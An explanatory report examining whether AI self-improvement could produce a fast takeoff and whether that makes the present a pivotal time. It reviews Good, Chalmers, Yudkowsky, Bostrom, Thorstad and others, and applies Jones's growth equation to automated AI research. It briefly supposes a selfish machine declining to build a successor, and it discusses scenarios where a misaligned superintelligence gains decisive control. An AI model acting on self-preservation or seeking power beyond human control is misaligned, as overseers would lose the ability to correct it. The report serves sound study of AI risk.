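# Fast AI takeoff and the claim that we live at a pivotal time

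## What are the two claims, and how might one support the other?

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Some researchers expect it to take months or less, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build better systems, which would be even better at that research. Partly for this reason, some philosophers and writers on the long-term future hold that we live at the most influential or the most dangerous time in all of human history, including the future.

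The mathematician I. J. Good named the first idea the "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that packs years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but strong enough that governments should prepare.

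An intelligence explosion requires more than recursive self-improvement, which is AI helping to make AI. Recursive self-improvement is already happening, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues. It also comes in degrees. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages, summarises Eric Drexler's account of a scale that runs from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself. At any point on this scale, progress may or may not accelerate.

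Much of the current debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. (People in the field use "compute" to mean both the chips and the calculations they perform.) The software version attracts attention because its feedback loop is short. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

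The best-known wording of the second claim comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history" and called the next few centuries humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period". The philosopher William MacAskill traces the claim back to Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) observes that Parfit's books assert the claim in passing, without arguing for or against it. *Hinge of history*, a wiki entry from the effective altruism movement, lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer Holden Karnofsky among its later endorsers.

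### What counts as a fast takeoff

Nick Bostrom timed the takeoff by the clock in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His clock starts when a machine is roughly as intelligent as a human being and stops when it vastly exceeds the combined intellectual powers of humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives his three bands:

- fast: minutes to days
- moderate: months or years
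- slow: decades or centuries

Bostrom chose the bands with people's ability to respond in mind. Governments could react to a takeoff that lasted decades, and engineers could test each slightly stronger system before building the next. In a takeoff that lasted hours, almost everything would depend on what people had prepared beforehand. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

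Usage has loosened since. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on present disagreements about AI risk, uses "fast" for a takeoff that yields vastly superhuman AI within months. This report likewise uses "fast" for months or less and "slow" for many years, so a takeoff of two or three years is neither. This definition of "fast" includes the quicker part of Bostrom's moderate band. How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins, which people in the field discuss as "timelines".

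In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different measure based on world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be drastic. World output now grows by about 3.5% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, more than five times the present rate, and a year of 100% growth would follow.

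The abrupt case would have almost no precedent. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, searched estimates of past world output for doublings that broke Christiano's pattern. The group found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It found another, less certain because the records are sparse, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution did not break the pattern.

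Bostrom measures machine intelligence and Christiano measures the economy, and authors differ in other ways about what "fast" means. The economist Robin Hanson is usually counted as an opponent of fast takeoff, yet he has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months. He rejects the "hard takeoff" or "foom" scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a single AI quickly becomes too powerful for the rest of the world to control. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether one project would leave all the others behind or many would advance together.

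Other writers use "slow" to mean smooth. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measures a technological jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once, and a takeoff without such jumps is "continuous". A continuous takeoff can still be quick, and *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that it might well take less calendar time than one with jumps. Gradual progress in AI can also look sudden in economic data. In the scenario of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI improves gradually but makes up so little of the economy that total output barely responds until AI is close to transforming everything, and then output leaps.

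Planned Obsolescence also measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year once AI can do all of the intellectual work in those fields. On the fast view, these fields barely advance while the software improves, then make centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop speeds up only once it includes robots and factories, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think that automated research would speed up science modestly, or merely keep it from stagnating.

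The definitions can classify the same takeoff in three different ways. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it in ten months, but factories and robots take several more years to catch up, so world output doubles over four years and later doubles in a single year. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's bands, slow by Christiano's test, and fast as this report uses the term.

### Influential, dangerous and eventful times

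Nearly everyone who thinks the present is uniquely important judges it by its effect on the very distant future. Longtermism is the view that such effects matter most, or are among the things that matter most. Much of its appeal comes from how many people may live in the future. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and MacAskill calculates that even at one billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people would still be born.

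Two kinds of event could shape such a long future. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. A collapse from which the survivors never recovered would count, as would a totalitarian state that never ended. Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or a distribution of power for a very long time. A bad enough lock-in is an existential catastrophe, but a good one might protect something worth having.

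The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time ever. A time's influence is roughly the amount of good a person can expect to do with a given amount of resources at that time. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. Its name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined in 1994 that civilisations on many planets discover science, acquire the means to destroy themselves, and either learn restraint or perish.

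In Sagan's story, the later fall in danger matters as much as the high danger now. MacAskill notes that if the danger were high now but even higher in some later century, that century might be more important than ours. If the danger stayed high forever, humanity could not expect a long future, and longtermists would lose their reason for treating its survival as enormously valuable.

Parfit's phrase "dangerous and decisive" combines two properties, but a time can have one without the other. Popular writing often adds a third property, that a lot is happening.

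An eventful time is one in which much changes. The century from 1925 to 2025 was clearly eventful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists quantum theory, penicillin, the atomic bomb, decolonisation and the internet among its developments. Whether any of these will determine what happens in a million years is a separate question.

A dangerous time is one in which catastrophe is likely. If a huge asteroid that nobody could deflect were a month from impact, that month would be as dangerous as any in history, but nobody alive could do anything useful for the long-run future.

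An influential time is one in which people can make a large difference, whether or not they do. MacAskill's example is a person in 1910 who knows what Adolf Hitler will do and has the chance to talk him out of politics. That person has great influence even if they never use the chance, and even if 1910 is otherwise a quiet year.

Influence also depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the species but had no way of knowing it, and he calls that moment pivotal but not influential. The word "pivotal" is useful because it fits any period on which the long-run future depends, whether or not the people living in it can do much about it.

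Parfit and MacAskill define the hinge of history differently. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that Parfit's hinge is a time when the survival of the species is especially uncertain. MacAskill's formulation includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will live after us, and therefore that humanity survives.

### Two routes from takeoff to a pivotal time

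In a fast takeoff, human thought, discussion and institutions would not keep up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, with people thinking and acting no faster than they do now. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A fast takeoff would force people to make decisions that important in that little time. Speed does not make a period important by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that if every process in history ran ten times as fast, only the dates of events would change.

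But hurried decisions matter to the distant future only if their results last, or if the period might end in catastrophe when humanity could otherwise have got past the danger. A fast takeoff could therefore make the present pivotal in two ways.

Route (a) runs through a lasting outcome:

1. A fast takeoff will happen soon.
2. It will fix some important outcome, such as who holds power or which values guide civilisation, for a very long time.
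3. People today know enough, and can do enough, to affect which outcome that is.
4. No other period offers people a comparable opportunity.
5. Therefore the present is the most influential time in history.

Bostrom's version is the starkest. He thought the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, after which its goals would determine how civilisation uses every resource within its reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a series of "forks in the road" rather than a single all-or-nothing event. These include choices about the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and the distribution of power over AI. Some could be hard to reverse even if the AI systems did exactly what their makers intended.

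Route (b) runs through a passing danger:

1. A fast takeoff will happen soon.
2. Existential risk will be high while it lasts.
3. If humanity survives it, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.
4. Therefore humanity is living through a time of perils, or is about to enter one.

Toby Ord's estimates show why AI has become central to this account. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the existential risk of the present century at about one in six, and attributed almost two-thirds of it to superintelligent AI with goals at odds with ours. People have proposed several reasons why the risk would later fall. Humanity might become wise enough to handle its technology, or might spread to other planets. Many who expect superintelligence think it will solve humanity's remaining problems, including the dangerous ones, if its makers can keep its goals in line with human ones.

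Route (b) establishes that our time is dangerous, but to show that it is also influential, it needs the further premise that people today can reduce the risk. If we also assume longtermism, it seems to follow that the best ways of reducing the risk have astronomically high expected value. This is known as the astronomical value thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad has modelled how much it depends on the risk falling later.

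A takeoff that ended in human extinction would fit both routes, since extinction is both a danger realised and a lasting outcome. Other takeoffs might fit only one. A peaceful takeoff might settle who owns the solar system for a million years at little risk to anyone, which would fit route (a). Another takeoff might bring a few terrible years of engineered plagues until defences caught up, but leave later generations as free as before to choose their values and institutions, which would fit route (b).

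Either of the two original claims can also be true without the other. AI might far surpass human ability within months and then level off, and society might adapt with every important choice still open to later generations. Or AI might permanently fix the future in a way that nobody alive today could foresee or influence. In neither case would a fast takeoff make the present the most influential time. Conversely, the present could be pivotal without a fast takeoff. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could make this a time of perils even if AI advanced slowly, and a takeoff spread over thirty years could still end in lock-in. Parfit told an Oxford audience in 2015 that this was the most critical part of human history, giving a large asteroid as his example of the danger and settling other planets as the remedy.

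## Why might a machine that can design machines improve rapidly?

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives an early version of the argument for a fast takeoff, in the form of a construction plan. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would get them a baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage Good expected an explosive development of science, meaning one "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

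The famous version of this argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

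Good's conclusion requires a further premise, roughly that each gain in ability yields a comparable further gain. If people built the first such machine, and it is better than people at building machines, then it can build something better than itself. But this doesn't establish how much better the second machine would be, or how much the second could add in building a third. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition of the process implicit. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by 10%, the next generation adds 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Each machine designs a better one forever, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. If each generation instead adds 10%, intelligence passes a hundred times the starting level after 49 generations.

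A teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley challenged the argument for an intelligence explosion with an analogy. The teacher imagined a "superteacher", whom we train to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers train other teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects a teaching explosion. We may be unable to train a superteacher, or a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. An advocate of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different.

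### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers, who retells the Berkeley story, has done the most to turn Good's paragraph into an argument that people can inspect. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets it out as follows:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human being.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human being.
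3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore there will be such an AI.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should do it faster. The second premise relies on making AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, but biological reproduction is not, because getting better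 at it does not produce more intelligent children.

The third premise describes Good's intelligence explosion. The first superhuman AI surpasses its makers by some margin, and Chalmers supposes that every later system can build a successor that surpasses it by at least the same margin. A long enough chain of successors would then reach any level of intelligence. This supposition depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

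By "soon", Chalmers means within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, because superhuman AI would run on hardware much faster than the brain, but his argument does not depend on this. So even if his argument is sound, it does not establish a takeoff of months, which would require a further premise about how long each generation lasts.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2012), his reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier paper, answered that his definitions already set a minimum size for each increase. This is logically correct, but McDermott could instead deny that machines capable of the next full-sized increase will keep appearing. Chalmers accepts that the matter may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that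 none of his commentators focused on it.

Chalmers's own evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He says that small differences in design ability among humans seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) raises two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as interchangeable, although some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and far worse at designing computers. I think both objections succeed against the Turing example as evidence, but they leave open whether the thesis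 is true.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument that does not depend on the thesis. Even if AI reached a limit in the quality of its thought, computers could still run more minds and run them faster. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Whether or not such a being counted as more intelligent than those geniuses, its effect on the world would be close to that of an intelligence explosion.

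The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first. He therefore restates it in terms of specific capacities. If better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, then programming ability will explode, and abilities correlated with it will increase too. These might include scientific reasoning but not wisdom. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry in distinguishing "narrow" from "broad" capabilities, since AI might get rapidly better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most of the work that the economy values.

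Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might prevent the research, or the machines might see no advantage in creating their replacements. Good had noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want a successor, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### The return on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how fast an AI could improve if it tried to improve as fast as possible, leaving aside its motives. He treats this as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thought, and each of these lets it think more or better afterwards. He therefore asks how large the return is on cognitive work reinvested this way.

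He illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The behaviour of their pile of uranium and graphite depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

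The neutron level grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With a k of 1.0006 and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both the return on each trip around the loop and the time each trip takes. For the same return, an AI that had to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would improve much more slowly than one that could rewrite its own software in an afternoon.

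Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In the "fizzle", k is below 1. Each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so even an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann would find that the easy discoveries had already been made, and it might not repay its cost. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short.

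He expects the explosion for two main reasons. One is that humanity has never been able to use its gains to improve its own brains. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but the people who used them had brains of roughly the same size, speed and design as before. An AI could improve its own equivalent of a brain, so estimates of what it could do based on the growth of the human economy should be too low.

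Human evolution also suggests that improvements in intelligence do not become steeply harder to find. If they did, each successive step should have taken far longer, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Good's plan relied on a similar observation, that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby but creatures in human form existed for only about a million of them.

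This is evidence against the view that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve just below the human level. It is weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to improve above that level, and Yudkowsky calls his summary "incredibly oversimplified". The number of years evolution took is also a poor guide to how many researchers an engineering project would need.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put the same question in the form of a fraction:

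rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Suppose that an AI has an intelligence of 10 on some scale and does 10 units of research a month on improving itself. If its recalcitrance is also 10, meaning that each additional point of intelligence takes 10 units of research, it gains one point a month, a growth rate of 10%. Later it reaches an intelligence of 20 and does 20 units of research a month. Its growth rate then depends on how its recalcitrance has changed.

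| Recalcitrance at intelligence 20 | Gain per month | Growth rate | If the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (half as high) | 4 points | 20% | growth accelerates |
| 10 (unchanged) | 2 points | 10% | growth is exponential |
| 20 (twice as high) | 1 point | 5% | gains stay constant |
| 40 (four times as high) | half a point | 2.5% | gains shrink |

The AI does twice as much research as before in all four cases, but its growth rate still falls in the last two. A self-improving AI's percentage growth rate rises only if its research ability increases faster than the difficulty of the problem.

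Bostrom's most explosive model corresponds to the first row. With his figures, as Thorstad reports them, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. (Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model would stop fitting the facts before then.)

Bostrom uses the history of computing to explain why recalcitrance might fall as an AI got better. He supposes that a roughly constant amount of human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which is about the historical rate of improvement from Moore's law and better software combined. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so if the effort per doubling stays constant, the effort per unit halves each time.

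Thorstad rejects both parts of the supposition. The effort was not constant, because the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Doubling the number of transistors also does not double intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The history of chips therefore does not support the first row of the table.

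Bostrom had other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Programmers might quickly simplify the first simulated human brain so that it ran faster, an AI might read the whole Library of Congress, or one clever insight might be all that was missing. Thorstad finds some of these plausible ways for AI to improve, but he sees no reason to think any would keep recalcitrance low for long. He regards the suggestion about a single insight as a restatement of the hope Bostrom was supposed to be defending.

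### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad attacks the hypothesis that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His main objection is that such a claim needs very strong evidence. Accelerating trends have misled forecasters before. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that one well-known model, published in 1960, predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

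Thorstad's first specific objection, which applies directly to the proportionality thesis, is that ideas get harder to find because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research in the United States yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem because the difficulty lies in the subject matter.

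Advocates can accept all of this and still expect an explosion. Effort on chips rose eighteenfold, but the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. Human engineers produced that exponential growth despite the rising difficulty, while thinking at the same speed throughout. Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if the engineers had been running on the chips. They would have become faster with every generation of hardware, and it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just when AI began to design them. This is a good reply to the claim that rising difficulty must stop the loop, but it assumes that faster chips would have sped up engineering proportionately, including the parts that involve factories and experiments.

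Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Self-improvement might likewise have to wait for mines, power stations or chip factories. Yudkowsky answers that an AI, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down. It would also prefer quick returns. An improvement that multiplies ability by 1.001 every hour is worth more than one that multiplies it by 100 in a year, because the hourly gains compound to a factor of about 6,300 over the year.

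Such an AI could still run out of quick improvements, so the reply does not remove the bottleneck. But a bottleneck that limited AI research to ten times its normal speed would still allow ten years of progress in one year. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against growth over many orders of magnitude than against the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, in which years of progress fit into months. He grants that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

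Physical limits raise a similar issue, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom and engineers cannot go on shrinking them. Nobody in the debate denies that there are limits, but it is unclear how far above the human level they lie. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the top. Yudkowsky notes that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He infers that a mind could physically run a million times faster than ours, and could then fit all the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing into 21 hours.

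Thorstad's last objection is that capability grows more slowly than the inputs to it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require the inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

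Part of this dispute is about the choice of scale. Elo ratings, which measure playing strength in chess, are designed so that a fixed difference in points gives a fixed chance of winning. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against any fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. The same results can look slow or explosive depending on the scale, as Chalmers warned. For a takeoff, the relevant measure of progress is its effect on AI research, which chess ratings don't capture.

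Chess also shows how much software can contribute. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 while doing about a fifth as many calculations per second.

### Would the loop close inside one machine?

In Yudkowsky's picture of a takeoff, a single project pulls ahead of all the others. Hanson disputed this in a 2008 online debate with him, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, later published as a book. Hanson argued that progress comes mainly from many small innovations, which spread between projects through trade and imitation. One AI would contribute only a tiny share of the improvements it used, and would have strong reason to exchange them with others. On this view, improvements feed back through the whole economy, and no single machine gets far on its own.

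Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was thinking about copies of human minds, which may be the least valuable use of more computing power. One could instead make faster, larger or better-designed minds. He argued that better-designed minds should matter more than additional ones, because no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one human. Hanson answered that he had left these factors out of his economic model for simplicity and did not consider them negligible.

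This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about method. Hanson distrusts new theories about unfamiliar events and prefers to compare such events with similar ones in the past. He counts four earlier transitions to faster growth: animal brains, human beings, farming and industry. He inferred from their statistics that the next transition might leave the economy doubling every week to every month. Yudkowsky objects that people who reason this way each pick different past events and get different answers. He wants a model of the underlying causes, because a trend that depends on human researchers should change once the researchers are no longer human. But Hanson can fairly reply that nobody has tested such a model.

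If Hanson is right about shared innovations, one AI is unlikely to take over the world, but a worldwide takeoff could still be fast.

Christiano disputes the idea of a sudden start. In the 2018 essay that proposed the test based on doublings of world output, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some task, someone will probably have built one that is slightly worse at it. Because many people want such systems, they will already be using the slightly worse one. By the time an AI can automate all AI research, earlier AIs will have been automating most of it, and progress will already be faster.

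The usual counterexample to gradual progress is human evolution. Humans developed science and technology abruptly, although their brains were only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so a large improvement in that ability could remain unrealized for a long time. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to miss such an improvement.

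A series of slightly better AIs could lead to a point where progress begins to sustain itself, much as gradual changes to Fermi's nuclear pile led to a self-sustaining reaction. Fermi pulled out the control rod a few inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last pull, it kept climbing because k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, had passed 1. Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect warning signs and no large jumps in capability, but it cannot establish how quickly the last stages would go by.

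In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, challenged the idea of intelligence that the whole argument uses. He argued that intelligence is always a fit between a mind, a body and an environment, and that people solve problems largely with the language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations made. In his view, a cleverer brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more, so a machine could not cause an intelligence explosion by improving its own "brain". He added that science is already a self-improving system, and that it seems to advance at a steady pace although the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

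Several of Chalmers's commentators made related points about the body and culture. Chalmers answered that AI developers can supply both by giving an AI a robotic body, surrounding it with other intelligent systems or simulating an environment for it. AI systems can also learn from human books and use human tools. So the dependence of intelligence on its surroundings does not rule out an explosion, but an AI's surroundings might have to improve along with it, and laboratories and institutions may change more slowly than software. Chollet's remark about science is harder to answer because it is another example of the diminishing returns Thorstad describes.

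### What needs measuring

A machine's ability to design a better machine does not imply that improvement will accelerate, and diminishing returns do not imply that it will stall. Cunningham and colleagues make the first point against Good, arguing that even complete automation of AI research may not lead to an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

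How rapidly such a machine improves depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one, how quickly that search gets harder, and how long each cycle takes. Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough estimate of the first. They measure capability on an index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold, but there are signs that it has been rising.

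Even good measurements may capture efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord observes that recent models of takeoff mostly track the amount of AI labour that a given stock of chips can supply. In these models, a company might go from the equivalent of a million researchers to a billion, all about as able as the first million. Good was thinking of machines more able than any researcher. An AI company could pursue both kinds of improvement, so Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound on how explosive the process could be.

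## When would automated AI research outrun diminishing returns?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to illustrate a model of this efficiency loop. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. After some number of further papers, they can run four, and so on.

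Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more papers than the one before. If the first takes two papers, the second takes three and the third takes four and a half. Ideas are getting harder to find, but each doubling also doubles the automated workforce, while the work grows by only half. Each doubling therefore takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes two months, the second takes one and a half and the third takes just over one. At that rate, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

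Now suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. Successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time. Every doubling then takes two months, and growth is exponential.

### Jones's equation

Economists have a more general version of this model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century although the number of researchers grew exponentially. Its central equation is:

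dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI, A is software quality. If this year's algorithms need a third of the compute last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value, because researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 41%.

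The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could raise A by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 1, the percentage they can add each year halves each time A doubles.

Whenever β is above 0, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the workforce grows too. The rise in L^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), which happens when:

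growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Research drives progress within the model, but the long-run speed of progress depends on how fast the workforce grows, which is set outside the model.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort or r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy example, r is about 1.7 in the explosive case and 0.6 in the fizzle.

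The value of r differs greatly between fields. In the United States, research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41% (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). Dividing productivity growth by input growth gives an r of 0.27. For computer chips, r is roughly 5, since about four doublings of research effort led to roughly twenty doublings in the number of transistors on a chip.

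Even with r this high, chip progress did not accelerate without limit, because human engineers did the work and better chips did not produce more engineers.

### What changes when AI supplies the labour

Once AI does all the research, L depends on A. Let C be the stock of compute that runs the AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same compute runs twice as many of them, so L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

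dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion C stays fixed, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. Dividing both by β turns this condition into r > 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β.)

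Taken literally, an r that stayed above 1 would produce growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits.

Even if r is below 1, software could improve rapidly for a while. Forethought considers a case where software quality doubles in the first month after full automation. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings would improve software about thirtyfold in under a year. Forethought roughly estimates that this is similar to the current yearly growth in the capacity of the best AI systems, which includes gains from more and better hardware. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

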